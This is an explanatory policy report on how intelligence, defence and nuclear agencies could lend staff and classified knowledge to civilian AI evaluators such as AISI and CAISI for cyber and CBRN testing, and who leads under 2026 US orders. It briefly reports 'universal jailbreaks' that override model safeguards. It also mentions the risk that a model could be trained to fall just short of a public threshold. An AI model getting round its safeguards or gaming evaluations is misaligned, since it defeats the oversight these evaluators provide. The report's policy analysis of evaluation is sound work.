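# How security agencies can support a civilian AI evaluation body with staff and data on cyber and CBRN risks

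## What civilian evaluators do and what security agencies know

An AI evaluation body is a civilian government unit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and tests the strength of the safeguards developers build in to stop misuse. Britain set up the first one, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in autumn 2026.

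These bodies provide information to governments and AI companies but do not license anything. The AI Safety Institute (2024) described itself as a secondary check, not a regulator, and said it did not aim to designate any system as safe. Companies hand over their models voluntarily and decide for themselves what to release. The evaluators' resources are modest. The AI Security Institute puts its funding at £66 million a year and its technical staff at over 100, while CAISI receives $10 million, roughly an eighth of the British sum, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

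Both bodies test whether a model might help with cyberattacks or with chemical or biological weapons. Intelligence, defence and nuclear-weapons agencies hold much of what is known about how such attacks succeed or fail, and much of that knowledge is secret. Following one of an evaluator's tests from start to finish shows why it might want that knowledge.

### How a capability evaluation runs

The evaluator first needs access to the model, preferably before public release and with reduced safeguards. CAISI said in May 2026 that developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Versions with weaker safeguards are useful because a refusal to answer a question about nerve agents doesn't show whether the model could answer it. Refusals are also unreliable. The AI Security Institute's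 *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that the institute found "universal jailbreaks", techniques that override safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested.

The cheapest evaluations to run are question sets, which a computer can put to a model in bulk. The AI Security Institute (AISI) keeps two private sets, one in biology and one in chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In longer tasks, the model writes a full laboratory protocol or works on its own, with tools, in a simulated computer network. In red-teaming, human specialists try to elicit the most harmful behaviour the model is capable of. The most expensive design is the uplift study, which Ilott and Leung, in *Our First Year*, compare to a randomised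 trial. Some people attempt a task with the model and others without it, and the uplift is the difference in their results.

Scoring is easy when a task has one right answer, such as a hidden string of text that the model must find by breaking into a practice system. Laboratory protocols are harder to score because they have no single right answer, so AISI has two grading models mark each one from 1 to 10 against a rubric. A score below 5 means that the protocol lacks at least one essential component. The rubric was then checked through laboratory work on a selection of the protocols.

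A model's raw score means little without a human score to compare it with. People with doctorates or equivalent experience got 38% on the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) biology questions and 48% on its chemistry questions. By 2025 the best models beat the biologists by up to 60%. That figure seems to be relative to the human score, which would mean about six correct answers in ten. In cyber, the comparison is usually with the time human experts need for a task. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its narrow cyber tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest, which it says could be too high or too low. In an uplift study, the baseline is a group without the model. Non-experts who used frontier models to write a virology protocol had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This is a ratio of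 odds, so it doesn't mean they were 4.7 times as likely to succeed.

The last step, which takes the most judgment, is to work out what the scores mean for the world outside the test. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, the institute's cyber team identifies scenarios in which AI could cause serious harm, defines the capabilities a model would need for each, asks how much expertise a person would need to get those capabilities out of the model, and builds a framework that connects test results to the scenarios. Each of these tasks depends on knowing something about real attackers.

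### What a score leaves out

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator asks two models a hundred questions about a type of weapon, and each gets sixty right. The first model's correct answers are all textbook material, and its forty failures include the handful of questions about points where people who tried to build the weapon got stuck. The second model gets some textbook details wrong that anyone could look up, but it answers the questions about those points correctly. Only the second model would change what an attacker can do, even though the two scores are the same.

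To tell the two apart, someone has to know which questions belong to the handful. A PhD in the right subject may not be enough, because that knowledge comes from studying actual weapons programmes and failed plots, which most academic scientists never do. Without it, the evaluator can measure a score of sixty out of a hundred precisely and still not know whether it is cause for concern.

AISI's staff caution that a model's compliance with harmful requests may not indicate risk, because compliance does not show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. They also say that their narrow cyber tasks cover only some of the capabilities relevant to real attacks.

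When OpenAI tested its o1 model for help with radiological and nuclear weapons, its testers used no classified information and no Restricted Data, the US legal category for nuclear-weapon design information. They wrote that this limited their ability to assess certain steps in weapons development. More unclassified questions would not have closed that gap. On the unclassified evidence, the testers believed that o1, with its safeguards on, could not meaningfully assist, but they added that a comprehensive evaluation would require collaboration with the Department of Energy.

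### Who holds the missing knowledge

NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* listed most of the relevant US bodies in November 2024 as the first members of a joint testing group. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, which announced AISI's new name, pointed to a shorter list of British bodies. The table gives each body's main work and what it can offer test designers.

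| Body | What it is | What it knows that bears on testing |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA) | US signals-intelligence agency, part of the Defense Department | How foreign states' hackers work, and which techniques are hard |
| Department of Homeland Security (DHS) | US department for domestic security | Threats to people and infrastructure inside the country |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Civilian cyber-defence agency within DHS | Which weaknesses attackers exploit in federal networks and essential services |
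| National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) | Arm of the Energy Department that maintains US nuclear weapons and works against their spread | Weapon design, and what a would-be builder lacks |
| National laboratories | Energy Department research sites, among them Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia | Hands-on weapons science, with secure computers to run it on |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | US medical research agency | The biology of pathogens, and what laboratory work with them demands |
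| GCHQ | British signals-intelligence agency | Foreign cyber operations against Britain and its allies |
| National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Part of GCHQ, and the national technical authority for cyber security | Attacks on British organisations and how defenders coped |
| Ministry of Defence | British defence department | Other states' military and weapons programmes |
| Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) | The ministry's science and technology organisation | Defence against chemical and biological weapons |

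NIH is a health agency, and most of what its scientists know is public. The other agencies have rules that restrict who may read at least part of what they know, and those rules shape every arrangement between an agency and an evaluator.

Governments classify information when its disclosure would damage national security. The United States uses three levels: Confidential for information whose release would cause damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. Britain uses Official, Secret and Top Secret, and Official covers most ordinary government business. A clearance is an official finding, after a background check, that a person may be trusted with information up to a stated level. People need a clearance to see classified information, but under the need-to-know rule they see only what their task requires, so a Top Secret clearance does not by itself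 entitle a chemist to read a file on a foreign hacking unit.

Hiring skilled people is not enough to give an evaluator access to classified files. Its machine-learning engineers may have no clearance, and those who do still need an agency to agree that their task requires a particular document. The computers and the room they use for testing must also be approved for the material.

CAISI's remit reflects the divide. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the body's current public description, gives it the job of leading "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security, and of coordinating with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence community on methods and tests. Any classified part of the work therefore depends on another organization's cooperation.

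### Five forms of support

Some kinds of help demand much more of agencies than others. Helping mainly takes specialists' time and risks exposing secrets, and only the most demanding kinds require large sums of money.

The lightest form of support is advice on threats. Agency analysts tell the evaluator which attackers and scenarios to worry about, and the evaluator writes its own tests. The cyber team at the AI Security Institute (AISI) gets this kind of help from the NCSC and the Laboratory for AI Security Research. The laboratory is a public-private partnership, and according to Plexal's *A public-private partnership dedicated to advancing AI security*, some of its experts come from the intelligence agencies. AISI's criminal-misuse researchers say experts on national security and serious crime "directly inform" the institute's approach. A few conversations require very little from an agency.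 The evaluator learns what to test for, but not whether the test it builds measures the right thing.

Agency specialists can answer that second question by reviewing the evaluator's own tests. They read the questions and the marking scheme and identify which items matter, which are trivial and which have a wrong answer in the key. In the invented case above, an afternoon of this might have been enough to separate the two models. CAISI has a channel for such reviews in the TRAINS Taskforce, an inter-agency group through which evaluators from across government regularly give feedback. Each set of tests takes days of scarce expert time to review, and more days when models become too capable for the set. A list of the questions that matter would also be useful to an attacker, so the reviewers' comments may be classified even where every question is public, and colleagues without clearance may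 learn only that the test has changed.

Loaned staff can help catch problems that never reach a reviewer because nobody at the evaluator recognises them. A specialist who works beside the evaluator's engineers for a year can object to a bad task as soon as someone proposes it, and can say whether a surprising result is alarming or merely odd. The lending agency gives up a person it probably cannot replace quickly, and the evaluator has to provide secure space if the specialist is to use what they know. People also move permanently, as did Adam Beaumont, AISI's interim director, who was formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer. A permanent hire brings the same experience but, unlike a loaned officer, has no way back to the agency's current files.

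Sharing test material or data is a bigger commitment because something leaves the agency's control. In a mild example, AISI and other parts of the British government together built a set of queries that ask for technical help with crime, some openly harmful and some seemingly innocent. AISI reworded and repeated the queries to make a large set, ran them on a variety of models, and had a language model grade each reply as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. The main advantage is that once the evaluator owns such a set, it can test every new model without going back to the agency. AISI concedes that the tests so far used only text and single questions, and measured only whether the model complied. Classified material is harder to share because officials must decide what may be released and to whom, the evaluator must store it securely, and a company may gain access to any question sent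 to a model on its servers.

At the far end, the agency runs the whole test itself. The Biden administration's *Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) directed the Energy Department, acting mainly through NNSA, to seek the ability to test models rapidly and systematically for nuclear and radiological risks. It called for infrastructure that could run both classified and unclassified tests, automated evaluations with regular updates, and an interface for human red-teamers. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports that NNSA also worked directly with the company, assessing its models for proliferation risk and then helping it build a classifier, an AI system that separates worrying nuclear content from benign content. Only a test run by the agency can make full use of the most sensitive knowledge.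 The agency needs its own staff and computers for this, plus a way to bring the model to them, and the civilian evaluator may receive little more than the agency's verdict.

### The case for support, and two doubts

The case for agency support rests on a division of labour. Evaluators have working relations with AI companies and have engineers who know how to get a model's full performance out of it, both of which most security agencies lack. Evaluators can also hire some subject knowledge. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruitment notice of December 2025, asks for cyber and biosecurity experts and for biologists. But no unit with $10 million a year can reproduce the experience of the ten national laboratories that the Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) names as participants in TRAINS. It also could not lawfully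 reproduce their secrets, whatever its budget, so borrowing staff and data from the agencies seems the obvious answer.

Evaluators may not need the agencies' secrets. AISI made considerable progress with public expertise. For its first cyber work it turned to Trail of Bits, a private security firm, whose experts divided an attack into stages and discrete tasks and compared how well models and experts performed them. Its biology baselines came from people with doctorates. The virology study needed volunteers and an internet connection, and it is arguably better evidence of the danger from novices than a classified question set would be, since novices have no access to classified files either. I find this argument fairly persuasive for low-skilled attackers.

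Civilian evaluation weakens as the attacker gets more skilled, because the model must then be compared with methods that states keep secret. It is weakest for nuclear weapons, where OpenAI's testers could not assess some steps at all from public sources.

The other doubt is whether evaluations would stay public under security agencies. A civilian evaluator can publish its work for outside researchers to check. The Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* (2026) reported that White House officials had told CAISI to halt its public assessments. It cited analysts who thought such sharing was unlikely to continue if security agencies gained more control. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national-security matter invites secrecy and pushes consumer protection, privacy and civil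 rights into the background. Others told the same reporters that moving CAISI closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) set up a classified assessment of models' cyber capabilities. The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that no outsider can validate the result, and proposes that federally funded research centres with cleared staff act as independent assessors.

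British experience suggests that an evaluator can work closely with security agencies and still publish its findings. AISI works with the NCSC, Dstl and the wider national-security community, and it has published two years of aggregated results in its trends report. But it withholds the details of high-risk tasks, and its published research agenda omits its work on dual-use science, which includes chemistry and biology. The risk to openness probably depends less on whether agencies help than on how they help. If they only give advice, the evaluator still owns its test and can publish the score, but it has no results of its own to publish if they give it the verdict from a classified test.

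## Deciding which agency leads and which ones contribute

The choice of lead agency mostly determines whether a civilian evaluator runs its own test or waits for another agency's verdict. The lead agency deals with the developer, picks the tests and keeps the results, and the other agencies respond to its requests. Since 2024, the United States has tried an arrangement chaired by a civilian evaluator and a newer one run by security agencies, and for now the two overlap. Britain chose a civilian lead in 2023 and has kept it.

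### NSM-25 and the TRAINS Taskforce

National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Biden issued in October 2024, is no longer in force, but it divided the work more clearly than anything that has replaced it. It assigned model testing by threat and by whether the testing was classified. The AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, became the government's main point of contact for developers and led voluntary, unclassified testing before release, including tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. It had 180 days to seek early tests of at least two frontier models. The NSA had 120 days to develop fast, classified tests of whether a model could speed up offensive cyber operations. The Energy Department led both classified and unclassified testing for nuclear and radiological risks. The Energy and Homeland Security departments and the institute had to jointly plan the classified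 evaluations for chemical and biological weapons.

Under this scheme, a developer could deal with one civilian office most of the time, while the agencies kept responsibility for the secret tests. AGORA, a database of AI policies, describes the *National Security Memorandum on AI* as applying primarily to government rather than the private sector, so companies still chose whether to take part.

TRAINS followed within a month, on 20 November 2024, and NIST described it as a way to implement the memorandum. The institute chaired it. The founding members came from the Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and Health departments, and included the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the NSA, CISA, the NIH and the ten laboratories. Each was to contribute expertise, technical infrastructure and resources, help develop benchmarks, and take part in risk assessments and red-teaming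 exercises. The group's remit covered critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities as well as cyber and CBRN risks.

By May 2026 the group had participants from more than ten agencies. It's hard to tell how much the group had grown, because NIST didn't name the agencies, and the founding list has four to sixteen participants depending on whether one counts departments, their component agencies or individual laboratories. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reported that one founding member, the Pentagon's digital and AI office, was renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November.

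The group's output is even harder to judge. The founding announcement promised new evaluation methods and joint assessments. NIST added a note to it in May 2026 about CAISI's change of name and the number of members, but the note mentioned no finished work. CAISI's own evaluations are the closest thing to a public product, and it's unclear how many of them drew on TRAINS members.

An obvious weakness of the design is that a chair in the Commerce Department can't order the NSA to do anything, and each agency decides how its own analysts spend their time. NSM-25 made some of the agencies' help mandatory because the president had signed it. Without that backing, TRAINS depends on goodwill and on whatever its members hope to learn from each other.

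### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump put new leaders in charge of cyber testing on 2 June 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Most of the argument since then has been about the wording of Section 3, which covers the testing of frontier models.

The opening clause requires the Treasury Secretary, the Defense Secretary (through the NSA's director), and the Homeland Security Secretary (through CISA's director) to act within 60 days. They must consult the White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director, the president's chief adviser on cyber policy), the president's science adviser, and the Commerce Secretary (through NIST's director). NIST can therefore give its views but can't veto a decision, and the order doesn't mention CAISI by name.

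Clause (a) requires these officials to develop and maintain a classified process for benchmarking models' advanced cyber capabilities, and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". They may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The NSA's director then makes "such a determination" after consulting a different, shorter list of people.

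| Body | Building the benchmark | Making the determination |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Joint lead | No named role |
| NSA | Joint lead | Decides |
| CISA | Joint lead | Gives advice |
| National Cyber Director | Gives advice | Gives advice |
| President's science adviser | Gives advice | Gives advice |
| Commerce, through NIST | Gives advice | No named role |
| Energy | No named role | No named role |

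So NIST is no longer even consulted when the decision is made. "Other agencies" may take part in the work as appropriate, so the leaders can include the Department of Energy or CAISI if they want to.

It is a little unclear what the NSA's director determines. The phrase literally refers to the threshold, but in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, a commentary from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Rosen and O'Brien take it to mean that the director chooses which individual models are covered. Their reading is probably the intended one. On the literal reading, nobody in particular would apply the threshold, since the next clause only has developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a model meets it.

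Clause (b) calls for a voluntary framework with three parts. Developers can ask whether a model under development is covered. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. They can also work with the government to choose those partners, which would get early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that offers a week is still within the framework. Theo Bearman, one of Rosen and O'Brien's colleagues, warns that outside evaluators have struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them, and argues for longer access.

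Clause (c) rules out reading any of this as a mandatory licence or pre-release approval.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and leaves unclear which organisations should do technical work such as building the benchmark. The service's list of agencies responsible for the benchmark omits the Treasury, which the order lists first. If Congress's researchers can read the assignment differently from the text, agency staff may well do so too.

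The order also covers only cyber capabilities. Bearman wants the definition of a covered model to include CBRN capabilities, so that the government doesn't miss other dangers while focusing on cyber. As written, the order would exclude a model that was poor at hacking but very good at teaching people to make poisons.

### The memorandum that replaced NSM-25

On 5 June, three days after the order, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds and replaces NSM-25 "and associated guidance". Its fifteen addressees include the secretaries of Defense, Energy, Treasury and Homeland Security and the heads of national intelligence, the CIA and the FBI, but not the Commerce Secretary.

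NSPM-11 is mainly about getting AI to soldiers and intelligence officers quickly, but it also contains several things a civilian evaluator would want. Through partnerships with AI companies, the Defense and Energy departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA may share threat intelligence, run joint red-team exercises and help vet the companies' staff. The memorandum also provides for data and model exchanges open to several security agencies, and requires the NSA and the intelligence director to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security. But the partnerships are between agencies and companies, the exchanges are among the agencies, and CAISI has no assigned role in any of them.

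The unclassified text contains no replacement for NSM-25's assignments for CBRN testing, either. It doesn't require the Energy Department to test commercial models for nuclear risk, or anyone to plan classified biological evaluations, though a classified annex might. The memorandum doesn't change any department's legal authority, so Energy can go on testing and the NSA can go on helping CAISI if their leaders think it worthwhile, but they no longer have a public instruction to do so.

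CAISI's best remaining claim to lead comes from the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan recommended that CAISI lead the evaluation of frontier models for national-security risks, together with agencies that have CBRN and cyber expertise. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) also records a narrower recommendation that CAISI study Chinese frontier models for censorship and Chinese Communist Party talking points. Both are recommendations, and an executive order outranks them.

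### What the deadlines produced

The order's 60 days ended on 1 August. Four days later, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House and companies were still working on safety measures, which neither had made public. Tucker also reported that lawmakers had criticized the administration's approach as "ad-hoc".

Some form of the voluntary framework probably existed by the end of August. ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026) reports that the White House told leading developers that month that the testing programme would exclude open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download. Officials would have needed at least a draft of the programme's terms to announce that exception. Yet Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, didn't say in late August whether the arrangement was fully running or whether any company had used it. In October,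 Mingyan Liu's memo for the Federation of American Scientists still treated the first round of assessments as something to prepare for. Three days later, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described CAISI as playing a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment, so the leaders seem to have involved other agencies, as the order allowed.

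The benchmark itself is classified, and outsiders can't tell whether it was ready on time or how good it is.

The order's programme now excludes open-weight models from testing before release, which matters for the division of labour. Nobody can recall these models once they are out, so there is good reason to test them beforehand. Chinese companies release many of the strongest ones, and CAISI already has the task of evaluating Chinese models. Whatever its standing in Washington, CAISI may be the only American body with a published reason to test these models.

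NSPM-11 gave officials until 3 September to produce the classified annex, a policy on governing AI in national-security systems, and a computing roadmap that was to include an AI test range. The company partnerships, the exchanges and the standard test methods, among other things, were due by 3 October. It is unclear how many of these were delivered. The annex is secret, and the test methods go to two White House officials before any publication, so there may be little public evidence of whether an agency met its deadline or missed it by months.

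### Britain and the European Union

AISI leads the testing from a civilian department. Security agencies, chiefly the NCSC and Dstl, contribute through lasting relationships with it, and the Home Office shares a team with it on criminal misuse. AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the British government created in 2023. The taskforce's advisory board included the director of GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser, so senior security officials already had a say in its priorities.

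The NCSC may be part of the reason this has caused less friction. It is part of GCHQ but spends much of its time advising companies and the public, so its staff are used to both secret and public work. The nearest American equivalent, CISA, is in a different department from the NSA and competes with it for a role. AISI's larger budget must help too, since an evaluator that can pay for its own engineers and computers needs less from its partners.

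The British arrangement is also vulnerable because Parliament has not put AISI into law. A prime minister could probably hand testing to GCHQ without legislation, though none has tried so far. Outsiders know the names of AISI's partners but little about who may refuse a request or who settles a disagreement.

The European Union's AI Act allows the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, to demand access to a general-purpose model in order to evaluate it, a power that CAISI and AISI lack. But the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the office has no European intelligence service to support it. The EU's small intelligence analysis centre depends largely on what national services choose to send. The AI Office can hire contractors with CBRN or cyber expertise and consult independent scientists. Unlike CAISI, it can't consult a sister agency that designs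 warheads or tracks foreign hackers, and it would have to negotiate for that knowledge with 27 governments.

### The dispute in Washington

The overlap between CAISI and the order's new process has led to a dispute within the administration. Most public information about the dispute comes from anonymous officials who spoke to reporters and have taken sides in it.

CAISI was already weak when the quarrel began. In April 2026 the White House asked its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign within days of his starting, and some officials told reporters that the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times. Chris Fall had the job by 5 May. *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026) quoted him welcoming CAISI's new agreements with those developers. The Associated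 Press reported in November that the replacement had resigned after a few months and that NIST's head was also serving as acting director. Throughout this period CAISI's budget was $10 million a year. Jessica Ji of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Gold that CAISI lacks the staff and computing power for rigorous testing on the scale of the big companies.

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed for security considerations to weigh more in model evaluation, and the June order was a victory for them. Cairncross was also among the officials behind the halt to CAISI's public assessments. Some colleagues resented his growing influence and thought the order had told a new group to do what CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman said the entire administration was working closely together. David Sacks, a White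 House adviser on AI, worried instead that an overzealous testing process could slow deployment, whoever ran it.

The complaint about duplication is partly right. CAISI was already testing unreleased models for cyber risks, and developers already knew how to reach it. But its remit covers unclassified evaluations, and the NSA had been responsible for classified cyber tests since NSM-25. The order mainly changed whom developers approach first. A developer with a dangerous model used to go to CAISI, a civilian office that could bring in the NSA. Under the order, the developer starts with other officials, who may or may not involve CAISI.

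The NSA then asked for much more than the order mentions. In late August, Kosiba said the agency wanted "access to all the models" and was talking to developers in order to carry out the voluntary testing. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the NSA as having a key role in the programme. But Kosiba was also talking about acquisition, so the agency that will judge the models also wants to use them. ExecutiveGov lists several forms the access might take, including use of a service on the company's computers and a copy of the model inside a government environment.

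In October, the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, according to a report in The Information relayed by Reuters. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with Commerce. By the same account, a senior Commerce official said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to co-manage CAISI six months earlier, around the time the April director left. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The Reuters and Associated Press reports may describe the same arrangement.

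On 4 October, Trump announced a new coordinating body, the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI). CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* lists its leaders as Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds Vice President Vance and Bessent. None of these six runs Commerce or NIST.

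The Force could help an evaluator by settling many of the disputes over which agencies lend which staff, since Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies and Kupor knows the hiring rules. But Trump described its job as broad coordination and outreach, including to religious organisations, and did not mention testing. Its first product is a report on AI's risks and opportunities, due within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That would put it around the start of February 2027.

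Meanwhile, the administration is relying on companies to check themselves. In September, six of them signed a voluntary accord that covers biosecurity and chemical threats as well as cyber, so the subjects missing from the June order now depend partly on corporate promises. In early December, iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported that the companies had promised to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and wanted the independent committee that will judge compliance to meet by 31 January 2027. Private auditors will need threat knowledge as much as CAISI does, but they have even less access to the security agencies' files.

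### Weighing a civilian lead against a security lead

Some thresholds stop working once they are public. A company that knew the exact benchmark could train a model to fall just short of it, and a hostile government would learn which skills the NSA considers hard. The NSA also knows how foreign hacking units operate, and a civilian chair learns only what the NSA chooses to share. These are strong reasons for the NSA to control at least some of the testing for cyber capabilities near the level of a state attacker.

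The same secrecy makes the programme less attractive to the companies it depends on. Liu notes that developers can't examine what the benchmark measures or check that the NSA treats every firm alike, and may decide that taking part isn't worth their time. If they do, the voluntary process misses the models that most need evaluation. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* considers the public, asking who gets to learn the evaluations' conclusions and how the secrecy affects trust in the United States and abroad.

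The NSA also has an interest in these models as a customer and as a spy agency. NSPM-11 requires it to bring in the most advanced models quickly, and part of its work is breaking into foreign networks. It may therefore see a model that excels at finding software flaws as a useful tool as well as a danger. It might still test the model fairly, but nobody outside the agency would be able to tell.

CAISI has the better public record in evaluating AI, with dozens of evaluations and engineers who do little else. The NSA may be just as skilled, but it has published too little for anyone to compare the two. Neither is the obvious leader on nuclear weapons, since the Energy Department has the expertise.

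The most common argument for CAISI is that developers trust it, but this argument should be discounted somewhat. OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI's power and asked for it to have more resources, and its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, praised CAISI's sophisticated testing. Microsoft's Natasha Crampton told CNN that CAISI adds "technical, scientific and national security expertise" to the company's own tests. These firms know CAISI's work firsthand, but they also have strong reasons to prefer an evaluator with no power over their release dates. Analysts told the Wall Street Journal that companies might fear delays if national-security officials judged their models risky.

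Anthropic's experience is better evidence that trust in the security agencies is a real problem. In June, parts of the NSA lost access to the company's Mythos 5 model during a supply-chain dispute (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration had also required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, and suggests that Congress consider how such steps affect industry compliance. A company in that position might hesitate to give its next model a month early to the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon. It might also hesitate to give it to CAISI, because CAISI's senior staff may now answer to the White House.

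On balance, the split in NSM-25 looks better than putting either civilian or security agencies in charge of everything. A civilian office can be the first point of contact and run the unclassified tests on every model. The NSA can then run its classified tests on the few that score high in cyber, and the Energy Department can do the same for nuclear risks. But under that plan, nobody close at hand could make a reluctant agency contribute. White House supervision could fix this, which is the best argument for the October move, provided the supervisors use their influence to get help for CAISI and don't interfere with its findings.

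Officials should be able to tell fairly soon whether such an assignment of roles works. If it does, developers would know which office to call, and a named person at each agency would answer CAISI's requests within days. Two agencies wouldn't unknowingly run the same test on the same model. When civilian and classified results disagreed, someone would be responsible for finding out why. NSPM-11 sets a low standard, calling only for agencies to "coordinate and deconflict engagements with industry partners when practicable".

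### An independent assessor

Liu objects to the NSA both setting and applying the standard because its mistakes could go uncaught. The NSA could label a harmless model as covered, wasting the developer's time and the government's effort, or it could pass a dangerous model, which the developer would then release without the safeguards it needs.

She proposes federally funded research and development centres as the assessors. These are non-profit or university-run institutions that work almost entirely for government sponsors. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), which contains her full memo, names four candidates: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, a centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure computers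 and defence contracts, and their sponsorship terms bar them from taking AI companies' money.

The agencies would write the classified benchmark as before. When a developer volunteered a model, the Defense Department would give one of the centres a task order and the developer would give that centre access. The centre would test the model in isolation, keep full logs, and report for each standard whether the model exceeds the threshold, doesn't exceed it, or the result is undetermined. The NSA's director would still make the final decision. Liu bases this on FedRAMP, the federal scheme for approving cloud services, in which accredited assessors check a provider's security and an agency official then decides whether to accept the risk.

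She suggests planning for $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that, with a smaller one-year pilot if money is short. She offers these figures as a starting point until the Defense Department and the centres produce a formal estimate. Even $30 million is three times CAISI's whole budget, and it would pay only for a check on cyber tests.

The proposal would help, though less than the label "third-party assessment" suggests. The centres are independent of AI companies, but all four depend on sponsors that help carry out the order, and they must fully disclose their activities to those sponsors. They would also test against a benchmark they had not written, so if the NSA's group had chosen the wrong tasks, the centres could apply the benchmark correctly and still get a useless result. The proposal would be useful because, if the NSA's director overruled a centre's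 finding, there would be a written report for an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee to read.

Bearman would go further and set access standards so that qualified outside evaluators could test models, partly because government staff may not keep up with the number of releases. Some of Liu's money might do more good at CAISI, where cleared engineers and a secure room would also support chemical and biological tests.

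### The House bill

Congress could settle part of this. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to put CAISI into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would rename the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year, double its present budget, for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that figure insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew what the centre needed. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre may hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favours a higher budget figure.

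A law would give CAISI a legal basis that no Commerce Secretary or presidential memorandum could remove. That should make agencies more willing to invest in working with it, because they have little reason to send their best chemists to a body that may not exist next year. More money would let CAISI build secure space and pay for its share of joint work, but an authorisation only permits spending, and the appropriations committees would still have to provide the money.

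But the bill's funding and hiring provisions wouldn't require the NSA to review any tests. The Science Committee oversees NIST, while the armed services and intelligence committees oversee the agencies that hold the classified information. So an instruction to lend staff or share data would fit better in the annual defence authorisation act or the intelligence authorisation that is often passed with it. To be useful, the clause would have to name the agencies that must help and name CAISI as the body they help. It should also specify who pays and who decides when an agency refuses.

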